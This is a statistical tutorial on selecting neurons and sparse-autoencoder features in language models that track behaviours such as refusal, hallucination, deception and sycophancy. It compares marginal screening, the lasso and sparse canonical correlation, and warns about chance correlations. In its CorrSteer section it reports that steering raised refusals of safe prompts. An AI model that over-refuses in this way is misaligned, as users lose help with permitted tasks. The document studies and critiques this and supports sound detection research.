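# Selecting Model Components That Track a Safety-Relevant Behaviour: Marginal Screening, Sparse Canonical Correlation and Calibration Against Noise

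## The selection problem: many components, few labelled responses

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it computes a great many internal numbers for each token. Interpretability researchers study these numbers, often to find the few internal units whose activity rises or falls with a safety-relevant behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, cheating on a task or hallucinating (stating something false as though it were true). A short list of such units could serve as an alarm that needs little compute while the model runs, or help an engineer decide where to intervene.

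Units can be selected by marginal screening, which ranks each unit by its own correlation with the behaviour, or by sparse canonical correlation, which searches for a small weighted group of units that together track one or more measures of the behaviour. With either method, the candidate units far outnumber the labelled examples, and in a large enough pool some will match the labels by chance.

### The data

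The researcher collects *n* responses from the model and records the activity of *p* components during each one. A component is any internal unit whose activity can be recorded as a number. These numbers form a table **X** with *n* rows and *p* columns, where $x_{ij}$ is the activity of component *j* during response *i*. A second table **Y** has the same *n* rows and *q* columns of behaviour scores. Often *q* is 1 and the score is a yes or no, such as whether the model refused. A study of refusal might also record how harmful the request was and how much of it the model answered anyway, so *q* would be 3.

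Two kinds of component matter here. The first is the feedforward neuron. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. As Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe the division of labour, the attention part of a layer moves information between tokens, while the feedforward part works on each token separately. In the models that Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, examined, the feedforward part takes an input vector $u_t$ at token *t* and computes

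$$z_t = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,u_t)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,u_t),$$

where the *W*s are learned matrices, σ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of $z_t$ is the activation of one neuron. A further matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, turns the whole vector into the layer's output, so each neuron adds its own fixed direction to that output, scaled by its activation.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that individual neurons are more likely than arbitrary directions in the residual stream to have a meaning of their own, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Even so, a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, because a model can represent more properties of text than it has neurons by spreading each property over several of them.

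Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo this mixing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that someone trains separately, after the language model is finished, to rewrite a layer's activation vector *u* as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it by two steps:

$$f(u)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,u+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat u = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(u)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

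The first step produces the long list, and the second rebuilds the original vector from it. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and a large number of non-zero entries. Each entry of *f(u)* is one SAE feature, which Lieberum and colleagues call a "latent". It is never negative and is exactly zero on most tokens.

Even small models have many candidate components. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, has 34 layers with 10,240 feedforward neurons each, and *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) searched all 348,160 of them. For the older Gemma 2 2B, the narrowest SAEs in the Gemma Scope release have 16,384 features at each of 26 layers, or 425,984 in all. The whole release has more than 30 million features, though many are probably near-duplicates. Its successor, described in the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025), covers every layer of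 five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The number of labelled responses has not grown in the same way. Gao and colleagues worked with 2,000. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) correlated every one of the Gemma 2 2B features with outcome scores, but they had only 108 samples for refusal, which they measured on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. That is nearly 4,000 candidate features per labelled response. When they repeated the selection with five random seeds and used the chosen features to push the model towards refusing, the success rate had a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points across seeds. On a multiple-choice knowledge test with 4,000 samples, the standard deviation was 0.6 points. The tasks differ in more than sample size, so the comparison is loose, but results were steady on all their benchmarks with 4,000 samples.

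### From many tokens to one number

A response may run to hundreds of tokens, and every component has a value at each of them, but the table **X** holds only one value per component for each response. Pooling reduces the series to a single number, commonly the mean over the tokens, the maximum, or the value at the last token. The last token is a reasonable choice because the model computes its value with access to everything before it. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that the mean dilutes a signal that is present on only a few tokens, while the maximum preserves it but is more sensitive to outliers.

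Suppose an SAE feature has the value 8 on two tokens in the middle of a 200-token response and is zero elsewhere. Its entry in **X** for that response would be 0.08 if we use the mean over tokens, 8 if we use the maximum and 0 if we use the last token.

No single pooling rule works best in every setting. Cho and colleagues chose features by correlation and then added them to the model's activations to raise refusals on HarmBench. With maximum pooling the refusal rate rose from 44.6% to 67.5%, while with mean pooling it fell to zero. Part of that fall may be due to how strongly the features were added, since pooling was used to calculate that strength as well as the correlations. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of detectors built on whole activation vectors, reports the best results for the last token. Its AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive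 example above a random negative one, was 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. Leaving the prompt out of the mean raised its AUROC to 0.932, so much of the loss came from averaging over text in which the behaviour could not appear. Gao and colleagues were also concerned about filler, so they used another language model, GPT-4o, to mark the words that carry the factual answer and averaged over those words separately from the rest.

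Gao and colleagues also changed what they averaged, because a neuron with a high activation can still add little to the layer's output if its output weight vector is short. They recorded the length of the neuron's contribution divided by the length of the layer's total output. This measure ignores the sign of the activation, so a neuron that swings from strongly positive to strongly negative may show no change.

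### Scoring the behaviour

The scores in the other table need as much care. Some come from a rule. Cavus and colleagues asked each question ten times and checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They labelled a question "faithful" if all ten responses passed and "hallucinated" if none did, and dropped the rest. Gao and colleagues also required ten out of ten, but they kept a question as a hallucination only if the model gave wrong answers and did not decline to answer. Cavus and colleagues' rule counts an explicit refusal as incorrect, so a question that the model declined ten times would be labelled "hallucinated", and a component that tracks declining would correlate with the hallucination score.

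Other scores come from a judge, usually a second language model that reads the text and grades it, or from the way the researcher built the example. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) used both. GPT-4o supplied the test labels for whether a conversation was high-stakes. For deception, each training pair contained the same true statement, cut off before its end, and differed only in whether the instructions called the assistant honest or deceptive. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, 29% of the negative examples were honest agreement, because otherwise a component that registers agreement of any kind would have looked like a component for sycophancy. A judge's random mistakes mostly weaken the correlations, but systematic mistakes are worse because they create correlations with whatever caused them.

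### Correlation, and its form for a yes/no score

With both tables filled, the simplest measure of association between component *j* and a score *y* is the Pearson correlation:

$$r_j=\frac{\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar x_j)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

The bars denote averages over the *n* responses. The value lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the units of either quantity. It measures only straight-line relations, so a component that is high for both very mild and very severe cases, and low in between, can have a correlation of zero.

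When the score is 0 or 1 the formula becomes simpler. Let π be the share of responses scored 1, let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the component's average activity in the two groups, and let $s_j$ be its standard deviation over all responses. The covariance works out to $\pi(1-\pi)(m_1-m_0)$ and the standard deviation of the score to $\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$, so that

$$r_j=\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}\;\frac{m_1-m_0}{s_j}.$$

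The correlation is the difference between the two group averages, rescaled. If a component averages 1.4 on refusals and 1.0 on other responses, with a standard deviation of 1, its correlation is 0.20 when half the responses are refusals and 0.12 when one in ten is.

The factor involving π is the same for every component, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but the division by $s_j$ does. Gurnee and colleagues describe ranking neurons by the plain difference in averages, which favours neurons with large activations. *NExT-Guard* (2026), a method for flagging unsafe text as a model generates it, divides the difference by the sum of the two groups' standard deviations. When the groups have equal size and equal spread, this score ranks components in the same order as the correlation. The two orders can differ for SAE features, which seldom have equal spread in both groups. For example, a feature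 that is inactive on all safe texts has zero spread on them.

A sparse feature's correlation with a behaviour can also depend on very few active responses. In a set of 100 responses, half of them refusals, a feature might be active in only five, always at the same level. If all five happen to be refusals, the feature's correlation with refusal is 0.23, even though it is zero on the other 95 responses.

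### Three different aims

A researcher who computes these correlations may be after any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Detection means predicting the behaviour in new responses from the activity of the selected components. It is judged by accuracy on data not used in the selection, and it matters little which components make that accuracy possible. In Mistral-7B, one of the models Gao and colleagues tested, a classifier built on their selected neurons distinguished correct from hallucinated answers to trivia questions with 78.4% accuracy. A classifier built on the same number of randomly chosen neurons reached 61.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Information about the behaviour is widespread enough that even a small random set of neurons carries some of it.

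Finding the components that co-vary with the behaviour is more demanding than building a detector, because every component listed must rise or fall with the score in the model's responses generally, not just in the *n* at hand. A detector can work well even if several of its components do not meet this requirement. Even a correct list does not establish localization, the claim that these components and no others carry the behaviour.

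The third aim is to find components that cause the behaviour, which requires changing a component's activity and observing the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method that scores SAE features by how they vary with the model's answers ranked one feature first and another 23rd. Setting the first to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while setting the 23rd to zero raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this case afterwards as an illustration, but they also prove that, for a broad class of models, no statistic computed only from observed activity and outputs determines the size, or even the sign, of an intervention's effect. Bajwa and Poesio found that for deception and high-stakes conversations, one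 fitting method gave better detectors and another gave better directions for steering the model. For sycophancy, the first method gave the better steering directions and the second gave the better detectors.

Marginal screening and sparse canonical correlation both address the second aim. They work from tables of observations and involve no intervention.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Brain-imaging researchers met the same problem earlier. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records a signal from each over time, and the analyst looks for voxels whose signal follows the task. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what emotion each person felt. They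 compared the signal during the photographs with that during rest. In the terms used above, the table had 140 rows, one for each image the scanner took, and 8,064 columns, one for each voxel.

Bennett and colleagues called a voxel active if its test passed p < 0.001, which noise alone would do about once in a thousand tests, and if it belonged to a group of at least three. Sixteen voxels qualified, some of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. This is unsurprising, because 8,064 tests at that threshold give about eight passes from noise. The grouping rule gave less protection than it seems to, because the standard processing blurs each image, so neighbouring voxels share their noise. Bennett and colleagues then repeated the analysis with two corrections for the number of tests. One controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of any false positive, and the other controls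 the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the hits. No voxel was active under either correction, even when they loosened the limit to 25%.

In the longer journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted how often researchers skipped this correction. Of the 260 studies of the relevant type that *NeuroImage* published in 2008, 67 reported no correction. Many instead relied on a fixed strict threshold, which stayed the same whether they were testing 15,000 voxels or 45,000. For the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B, a threshold of one in a thousand would let through about 348 neurons with no relation to the behaviour, enough to fill any short list. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that this problem also occurs in language models, reporting nominally significant correlations with the sentiment of film reviews inside a network with random weights.

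## Marginal screening: ranking each component by its own correlation

Marginal screening needs only the table **X** and one column *y* of behaviour scores. It relies on each component's marginal correlation, meaning its correlation with the score when all the other components are ignored, and it has three steps:

1. Standardize *y* and every column of **X** by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.
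2. Multiply each column by *y*, entry by entry, and average the products. This gives all *p* correlations in one pass: $r=\tfrac1n\mathbf{X}^{\top}y$.
3. Sort the components by $|r_j|$, and keep either those above a threshold or the *k* largest.

For the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B and 2,000 responses, the second step takes about 700 million multiplications, which a laptop does in seconds. Cho and colleagues avoid storing the table by keeping running totals of $x$, $x^2$ and $xy$ for each feature, which they update after every batch of responses and use to compute the correlations at the end.

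When the score is a yes or no, this ranking is the same as ranking by the two-sample *t*-statistic, because $t=r\sqrt{(n-2)/(1-r^2)}$ rises with *r*. The *t*-statistic is the usual way to test for a difference between two averages.

In the third step, a threshold can return an empty list, but the top-*k* rule returns *k* components even if the scores are random numbers. The correlations on such a list can still be high. Gong, Zhang and Liu (2017), in *Efficient test-based variable selection for high-dimensional linear models*, point out that for a fixed *n* the largest correlation among irrelevant predictors can come close to 1 if there are enough of them.

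### Sure screening

Scientists ranked variables this way, for instance to find genes that distinguish types of tumour, before there was a general theory of when it works. Fan and Lv (2008) supplied one in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of predictors plus noise, $y=\sum_j\beta_j x_j+\varepsilon$, and that only a few predictors, the relevant ones, have non-zero weights $\beta_j$. A screening rule has the sure screening property if the probability that it keeps every relevant predictor tends to 1 as *n* grows.

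The theorem requires each relevant predictor to correlate with *y* on its own. Its weight must be at least of order $n^{-\kappa}$, for some κ below ½, and its covariance with *y* must be at least a fixed fraction of that weight. The smallest marginal correlation among the relevant predictors may therefore shrink as data accumulate, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, the typical error of a sample correlation. The number of predictors, *p*, may grow very quickly, as long as $\log p$ grows no faster than $n^a$ with $a<1-2\kappa$. This limit keeps the largest sample correlation between *y* and any of *p* irrelevant predictors, which is of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$, below $n^{-\kappa}$.

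There is also a condition on how much the predictors move together. *Regularization after retention in ultrahigh dimensional linear regression models* (2013) states it as a limit on the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, which may grow no faster than $n^\tau$, with $2\kappa+\tau<1$. Language models probably strain this condition. If every pair of Gemma 3 4B's neurons had a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because they all respond slightly to text length, the largest eigenvalue would be about 3,480, which is larger than $n$ for a sample of 2,000 responses.

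A linear model with more weights than data points has no unique solution, so Fan and Lv suggest keeping fewer than *n* predictors, either *n* − 1 or *n*/log *n*. With the natural logarithm, the second rule keeps 23 components for 108 responses and 263 for 2,000. Their first simulation had 200 observations of 1,000 independent predictors, eight of them relevant, and keeping 50 predictors retained all eight with high probability. With 800 observations and 20,000 predictors, 18 of them relevant, they considered it safe to keep about 500. The *n*/log *n* rule would keep fewer predictors in both cases, 37 instead of 50 and 119 instead of 500, but Fan and Lv call that rule safe as well.

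At least 482 of those 500 predictors would be irrelevant. Sure screening protects against missing relevant predictors, and Fan and Lv intended it as a first stage. Their review, *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009), describes applying a finer method to the predictors that remain. *Sure independence screening in generalized linear models with NP-dimensionality* (Fan and Song, 2009) extended the theory to a class of models that includes logistic regression, the usual model for yes/no scores. Neither theorem protects against false inclusions, so neither is enough for a researcher who wants to present the top 20 neurons as the ones that vary with refusal.

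### Marginal regression against the lasso

The best-known alternative is the lasso, which fits all the weights together by minimising

$$\|y-\mathbf{X}\beta\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|.$$

The second term, often called an L1 penalty, sets most weights to exactly zero, and the components with non-zero weights form the selection. In *A Comparison of the Lasso and Marginal Regression*, Genovese, Jin and colleagues (2012) asked how much accuracy marginal screening, which they call marginal regression, gives up for speed. It needs on the order of $np$ operations, while a standard lasso algorithm needs on the order of $p^3+np^2$. They therefore argue that for very large problems, marginal screening is the better choice even if it only matches the lasso's accuracy.

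Genovese and colleagues first removed the noise and asked when each method recovers exactly the relevant predictors. Marginal regression does so if and only if the weakest marginal correlation among the relevant predictors is larger than the strongest among the irrelevant ones. The lasso's condition is that no irrelevant predictor may be too easy to reproduce from the relevant ones. This condition is the easier one to meet when the relevant predictors are uncorrelated with each other, but it can be much harder when they are nearly collinear, meaning that one of them is almost a weighted sum of the others. In an example with three relevant predictors, moving them closer to collinearity substantially shrank the range of irrelevant predictors for which the lasso's condition held, but did not change the range for marginal regression. In one simulated design, the lasso made 0.6 selection errors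 and marginal regression 10.4 under one setting, while under another the lasso made 10 and marginal regression 3.6.

With noise and independent predictors, the two methods perform alike. Genovese and colleagues assume that a share $p^{-\vartheta}$ of the predictors is relevant, each with a signal of $\sqrt{2r\log p}$ in units of the noise. If *r* is below ϑ, every selection method fails. If *r* is above $(1+\sqrt{1-\vartheta})^2$, both methods recover the relevant set exactly, and in between both recover most of it. For example, if 128 of 16,384 SAE features are relevant, ϑ is ½, and the two thresholds correspond to signals of about 3.1 and 7.5 standard errors. These are large-sample results, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

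The two methods are also closely related. The elastic net adds a penalty on the squared weights to the lasso's penalty. *A Comparison of Hamming Errors of Representative Variable Selection Methods* (2022) shows that it becomes the lasso when the added penalty is zero and, up to a rescaling, a form of marginal regression when the added penalty is infinite. Fan and Lv make a similar point about ridge regression, which has only the squared penalty. As that penalty grows, the estimates become less noisy and approach the marginal correlations, up to a rescaling.

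### A needed predictor with zero correlation

Suppose that two components have unit variance and a correlation of 0.5, and that the score is exactly $y=x_1-0.5\,x_2$. Then

$$\operatorname{cov}(x_1,y)=1-0.25=0.75,\qquad \operatorname{cov}(x_2,y)=0.5-0.5=0,\qquad \operatorname{var}(y)=1+0.25-0.5=0.75.$$

The first component has a marginal correlation of $0.75/\sqrt{0.75}\approx0.87$ with the score. The second has a correlation of zero, and more data will not change that. The first alone explains 75% of the score's variance, but the two together explain all of it.

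Genovese and colleagues prove that whenever the relevant predictors correlate with each other, some choice of weights makes a marginal correlation vanish. Exact cancellation is a coincidence. In this example the covariance of $x_2$ with the score is $\beta_2+0.5\beta_1$, which is zero only if the second weight is exactly −0.5 times the first, so two weights of equal size could not cancel. *On the support recovery of marginal regression* (2019) builds on this kind of observation by showing that marginal regression can have guarantees for a whole class of weights at once if the analysis accounts for their spread. Near-cancellation remains a practical problem because a small sample can't reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.02 from zero.

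Fan and Lv's remedy is to screen repeatedly. After selecting $x_1$, the researcher regresses the score on it and correlates the other components with the remainder. Here the remainder is $0.25x_1-0.5x_2$, which has a correlation of −0.87 with $x_2$, so the second round finds the missing component. As of 2013, according to *Regularization after retention*, nobody had worked out the theory of this repeated version.

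The first round therefore fails as regression, but it correctly finds the components that co-vary with the behaviour. Rearranging the equation gives $x_1=y+0.5\,x_2$, where $x_2$ and $y$ are uncorrelated. Suppose $y$ is how firmly the model refuses and $x_2$ tracks the length of the prompt. Then $x_1$ mixes refusal with prompt length, and subtracting half of $x_2$ leaves only refusal. A detector should use both components, but $x_2$ does not belong on a list of components that co-vary with refusal. Conversely, a component with zero weight in the regression may have a high marginal correlation because it is correlated with a relevant one. Regression theory counts it as a false positive, but it does belong on the list.

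### A crowd of near-duplicates

Copies cause problems for both purposes. Suppose that 30 SAE features have correlations of 0.95 with each other and 0.60 with refusal, and that another feature, uncorrelated with them, has a correlation of 0.50 with refusal. The top 20 will all be copies. Their average has a correlation of about 0.61 with refusal, barely above the 0.60 of a single copy. Combining one copy with the other feature would give a correlation of 0.78.

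All 20 entries co-vary with refusal, so none is a false positive. But they share one signal and should count as one finding, and the list omits the other feature. If the shared signal had matched the labels by chance, all 20 would be false positives. A threshold of 0.45 would have kept the other feature. Another solution is to group components that correlate strongly with each other and report one from each group, along with the group's size. The lasso tends to keep only a few of the copies, although which ones can change from sample to sample.

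### Comparing selection rules on neurons

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues listed the rules then in use for choosing *k* neurons for a small classifier. Three of these rules score each neuron and keep the top *k*. The score is the difference between the two groups' averages, mutual information (which also registers relations that are not straight lines), or the size of the neuron's weight in a classifier with an L1 penalty. They added two methods that choose neurons jointly. One repeatedly refits a classifier and drops the neurons with the smallest weights, and the other finds the provably best set, which is feasible only for small *k*. They compared the rules on more than 100 properties of text, such as its language or the part of speech of a word, in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. To save computation, both joint methods began by keeping only the neurons with the largest differences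 in averages. This step would have removed a neuron like $x_2$ before either joint method could use it.

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, compared a marginal rule with an L1 penalty for finding neurons that separate human from AI-written text. BERT is an older model that reads text but does not generate it. Their "neurons" are the coordinates of BERT's running vector at one summary token, 9,216 in total across 12 layers. For each of six text generators, they used 7,500 texts, half of them written by humans. The marginal rule kept a neuron if it passed a strict significance test and its own AUROC was above 0.7 or below 0.3. The other rule kept the neurons with non-zero weights in an L1-penalised classifier.

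They report that the two rules chose largely different neurons. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared neurons divided by the number on at least one list, ranged from 0.05 to 0.19. This measure is necessarily low when one list is much longer than the other. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of shared neurons, calculated from the average list sizes and overlaps.

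| Generator | Chosen by AUROC | Chosen by L1 | Jaccard overlap | Shared (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 491 | 74 | 0.127 | 64 |
| MPT | 784 | 61 | 0.054 | 43 |
| LLaMA | 308 | 64 | 0.139 | 45 |
| Mistral | 238 | 58 | 0.148 | 38 |
| Cohere | 38 | 72 | 0.185 | 17 |
| GPT-2 | 86 | 85 | 0.096 | 15 |

For the first four generators, between two thirds and nearly nine tenths of the L1 neurons were also on the AUROC list. The L1 penalty mostly shortened a long marginal list, as one would expect if that list contained many near-duplicates. For GPT-2, the two lists were equally long but shared only about 15 neurons, and most of the L1 neurons were weak individually and useful only in combination.

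Blicharz and Grunwald also argue that the L1 lists are better for the first four generators. They see no clear winner for GPT-2 and prefer the AUROC list for Cohere. Their evidence comes from ablation, which replaces neurons' values with their averages. They measure how much accuracy a classifier on all 9,216 neurons then loses. For MPT the loss was 6.90 percentage points with the AUROC list and 0.05 with the L1 list; for Cohere it was 0.28 and 1.06. They describe the test as ablating every neuron outside the list, so a small loss is good. But the L1 losses are identical to those they report elsewhere for ablating the listed neurons. If they ablated the listed neurons here too, the comparison is weak evidence of which list is better, because ablating 784 neurons will usually reduce accuracy more than ablating 61.

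### CorrSteer: correlation first, then intervention

Cho and colleagues use marginal screening as the first stage of CorrSteer, a method for steering a model by adding SAE features to its activations. They compute correlations only over generated tokens, not over the prompt, because they want to change the output. In Gemma 2 2B they skip the first layer and keep the feature with the highest positive correlation in each of the other 25. At every new token, they add each feature's output direction to the residual stream, scaled by the feature's average activation on successful responses.

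They tested three versions: the single best feature across all layers, one feature per layer, and a pruned set that keeps only those of the 25 per-layer features that improve results on validation data when added alone. The HarmBench score is the percentage of harmful requests refused. They used 169 safe prompts from XSTest, many of which sound dangerous, and 146 unsafe ones. The XSTest score is the percentage of these prompts that the model handles appropriately. The table gives means and standard deviations over five seeds.

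| Version | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.61 ± 2.78 | 86.35 ± 0.32 |
| Single best feature | 46.61 ± 0.76 | 86.77 ± 0.48 |
| One feature per layer | 73.75 ± 8.84 | 86.98 ± 1.45 |
| Pruned set | 66.08 ± 20.20 | 86.46 ± 0.37 |

When Cho and colleagues added only the feature with the highest correlation, the average refusal rate did not change, but adding one feature per layer had a large effect. Pruning, which tests each feature by intervention, made the results worse on average and far less stable. A likely reason is that they set aside only 3% of HarmBench, about 12 prompts, for validation. Choosing features by mutual information gave 65.43 ± 14.34, compared with 73.75 for correlation, but with five seeds this difference is too small to say which rule is better. On GSM8K (school mathematics problems), adding one correlated feature per layer lowered accuracy from 54.44%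 to 40.34%, with a standard deviation of 24.43 over three seeds.

Cho and colleagues tested different steering strengths on one seed. At the standard strength, refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2.37% to 21.89% (from 4 prompts to 37), while refusals on HarmBench rose from 46.4% to 60.36%. This suggests that the gain on HarmBench comes with excessive refusals, contrary to their conclusion. The overall XSTest score can hide such a change because additional refusals of unsafe prompts offset it.

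They also ran two controls, both only on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. In one they shuffled the correctness labels before selecting features, and in the other they picked features at random. When they forced the model to answer with one of the four letters, accuracy was 28.63% with shuffled labels and 28.66% with random features, close to the 25% expected from guessing and far below the unsteered model's score of about 55%. Without forcing, accuracy was 6.24% and 6.29%, compared with 52.21% for the unsteered model. These results show that adding arbitrary features ruins the model's answers and adding correlated features does not, but they don't show that each selected feature is related to success.

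The shuffle result is also puzzling. Only one layer produced a feature, with a correlation of 0.038, and no feature passed the threshold at the other layers. But the selection rule, as Cho and colleagues define it, requires only a positive correlation, and whatever the labels, some of the 16,384 features will have one. So the control seems to have used a stricter rule than the main experiment.

Neither control covered HarmBench, where Cho and colleagues selected features using 108 samples. Chance is an unlikely explanation for these features, since their correlations of 0.69 to 0.78 are well above the roughly 0.4 that noise alone would produce. However, some of them may track the wording of a refusal that is already under way rather than the decision to refuse. A typical refusal begins with words like "I am unable to", and the features were measured while the model was producing those words.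 Automatically written descriptions of the features include "negative sentiments or refusals", but also forms of the verb "to be", first-person pronouns and statements of identity.

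## Sparse canonical correlation: using several behaviour scores at once

When a study of refusal records three scores for each response, marginal screening gives three rankings and no rule for combining them. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, uses all the scores together. It finds a weighted sum of the components and a weighted sum of the scores that correlate with each other as strongly as possible. Sparse CCA also forces most of the component weights to zero and selects the rest of the components.

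### The objective

Suppose that every column of **X** and **Y** has mean zero. Let *a* be a list of *p* component weights and *b* a list of *q* score weights. Write $\Sigma_X$ for the covariance matrix of the components among themselves, $\Sigma_Y$ for that of the scores, and $\Sigma_{XY}$ for the *p* by *q* matrix of covariances between components and scores. CCA chooses *a* and *b* to maximise

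$$\operatorname{corr}(\mathbf{X}a,\mathbf{Y}b)=\frac{a^{\top}\Sigma_{XY}\,b}{\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma_X a}\;\sqrt{b^{\top}\Sigma_Y b}}.$$

The maximum is the first canonical correlation. Doubling all the weights leaves it unchanged, so we can require both square roots to equal 1. As Coleman, Replogle and colleagues (2018) explain in *Resistant Multiple Sparse Canonical Correlation*, the problem then reduces to a singular value decomposition. Setting $u=\Sigma_X^{1/2}a$ and $v=\Sigma_Y^{1/2}b$ gives

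$$\max_{\|u\|=\|v\|=1}u^{\top}Kv,\qquad K=\Sigma_X^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_Y^{-1/2}.$$

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum, $K=d_1u_1v_1^{\top}+d_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$, in which the *u*s are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the *v*s are too, and the singular values $d_1\ge d_2\ge\dots$ are nonnegative. For vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1, the largest value of $u^{\top}Kv$ is $d_1$, reached at $u=u_1$ and $v=v_1$. The second term gives the next strongest pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair. With three scores there are at most three pairs.

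### Why CCA fails when components outnumber responses

When *p* is at least *n*, $\Sigma_X$ has no inverse, so the formula for *K* cannot be used. The objective also becomes useless, because some weighted sum of components fits any score perfectly.

If two components have activities (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) on three responses, and the refusal scores are (1, 0, −1), weights of ½ and ½ reproduce the scores exactly. Weights of −½ and ½ reproduce the shuffled scores (0, 1, −1) just as well. In general, a column of *n* numbers with mean zero has only *n* − 1 free entries, so any *n* − 1 components can reproduce every possible score, provided that none is a weighted sum of the others. For the 108 refusal samples in CorrSteer, 107 such features out of 425,984 would be enough, and they would fit random labels as well as the real ones. With several scores, a perfect correlation takes slightly fewer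 components. Wiesel, Kliger and Hero (2008) point out in *A greedy approach to sparse canonical correlation analysis* that the sample correlation is 1 for any data once the total number of components and scores, *p* + *q*, exceeds *n*.

One remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonals of $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$, which makes them invertible. This method, the canonical ridge, gives a non-zero weight to practically every component, so it does not select a subset. Another remedy is to allow at most *k* non-zero weights and look for the best set. An exhaustive search for the best 20 of 16,384 features would compare roughly 10<sup>66</sup> sets. Wiesel and colleagues therefore use a greedy search, which starts with the component and the score that have the largest correlation and adds one variable at a time, solving one small CCA problem at each step. The search never drops a variable,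 so a poor first choice stays in the set.

### Replacing the covariances by diagonal ones

The most common fix is to treat the components as uncorrelated with each other, and the scores as uncorrelated with each other, by replacing $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ with diagonal matrices that hold only the variances. One statistical reason to do this is that 16,384 features have about 134 million pairwise correlations, too many to estimate well from 108 responses.

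If we also standardize every column, the diagonal matrices become identity matrices and *K* becomes the cross-correlation matrix,

$$R=\tfrac1n\,\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{Y},$$

a table with *p* rows and *q* columns that holds the correlation of every component with every score. No inverse remains. The selection problem is now an SVD of *R* with a sparsity requirement, and when *q* is small the SVD takes little work, because it needs only the eigenvectors of the *q* by *q* matrix $R^{\top}R$.

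If identity matrices replace the covariance matrices, the method maximises the covariance of the two sums instead of their correlation. Statisticians call this version partial least squares. *Sparse canonical methods for biological data integration* describes a sparse form that soft-thresholds the SVD of $\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{Y}$, so software for sparse canonical correlation and software for sparse partial least squares may run nearly the same calculation.

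### Four components and two scores

Suppose that four components have the following correlations with two scores.

| Component | Score 1 | Score 2 | Largest single correlation | SVD weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

To find the SVD weights, we first compute

$$R^{\top}R=\begin{pmatrix}0.87&0.44\\0.44&0.42\end{pmatrix}.$$

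Its larger eigenvalue is 1.139, and the entries of the matching eigenvector, $v_1=(0.853,\,0.522)$, are the weights of the two scores. Multiplying each row of *R* by $v_1$ gives the last column. For example, A's weight is 0.5 × 0.853 + 0.5 × 0.522 = 0.69. Dividing the column by its length, 1.067, would give the unit vector $u_1$ without changing the order.

Ranking by the largest single correlation puts C first, while the SVD puts A and B ahead of it. The better order depends on what the two scores measure. If they are two judges' ratings of the same behaviour, A and B are the better candidates, because a component that tracks the behaviour should correlate with both sets of ratings. C correlates with only one, so it may track a quirk of that judge, such as a tendency to count any apology as a refusal. But if score 1 measures refusal, score 2 measures the harmfulness of the request, and we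 want components that track refusal, C should rank first because it has the strongest correlation with refusal and none with harmfulness.

The diagonal assumption is false here, because the singular value is 1.067 and a correlation cannot exceed 1. Some of these components or scores must be correlated with each other. If the scores are uncorrelated and the components are related only through them, A and B have a correlation of 0.45, and the two weighted sums have a correlation of 0.82. Full CCA with the true covariances would also reach 0.82, so in this case the false assumption barely lowers the correlation.

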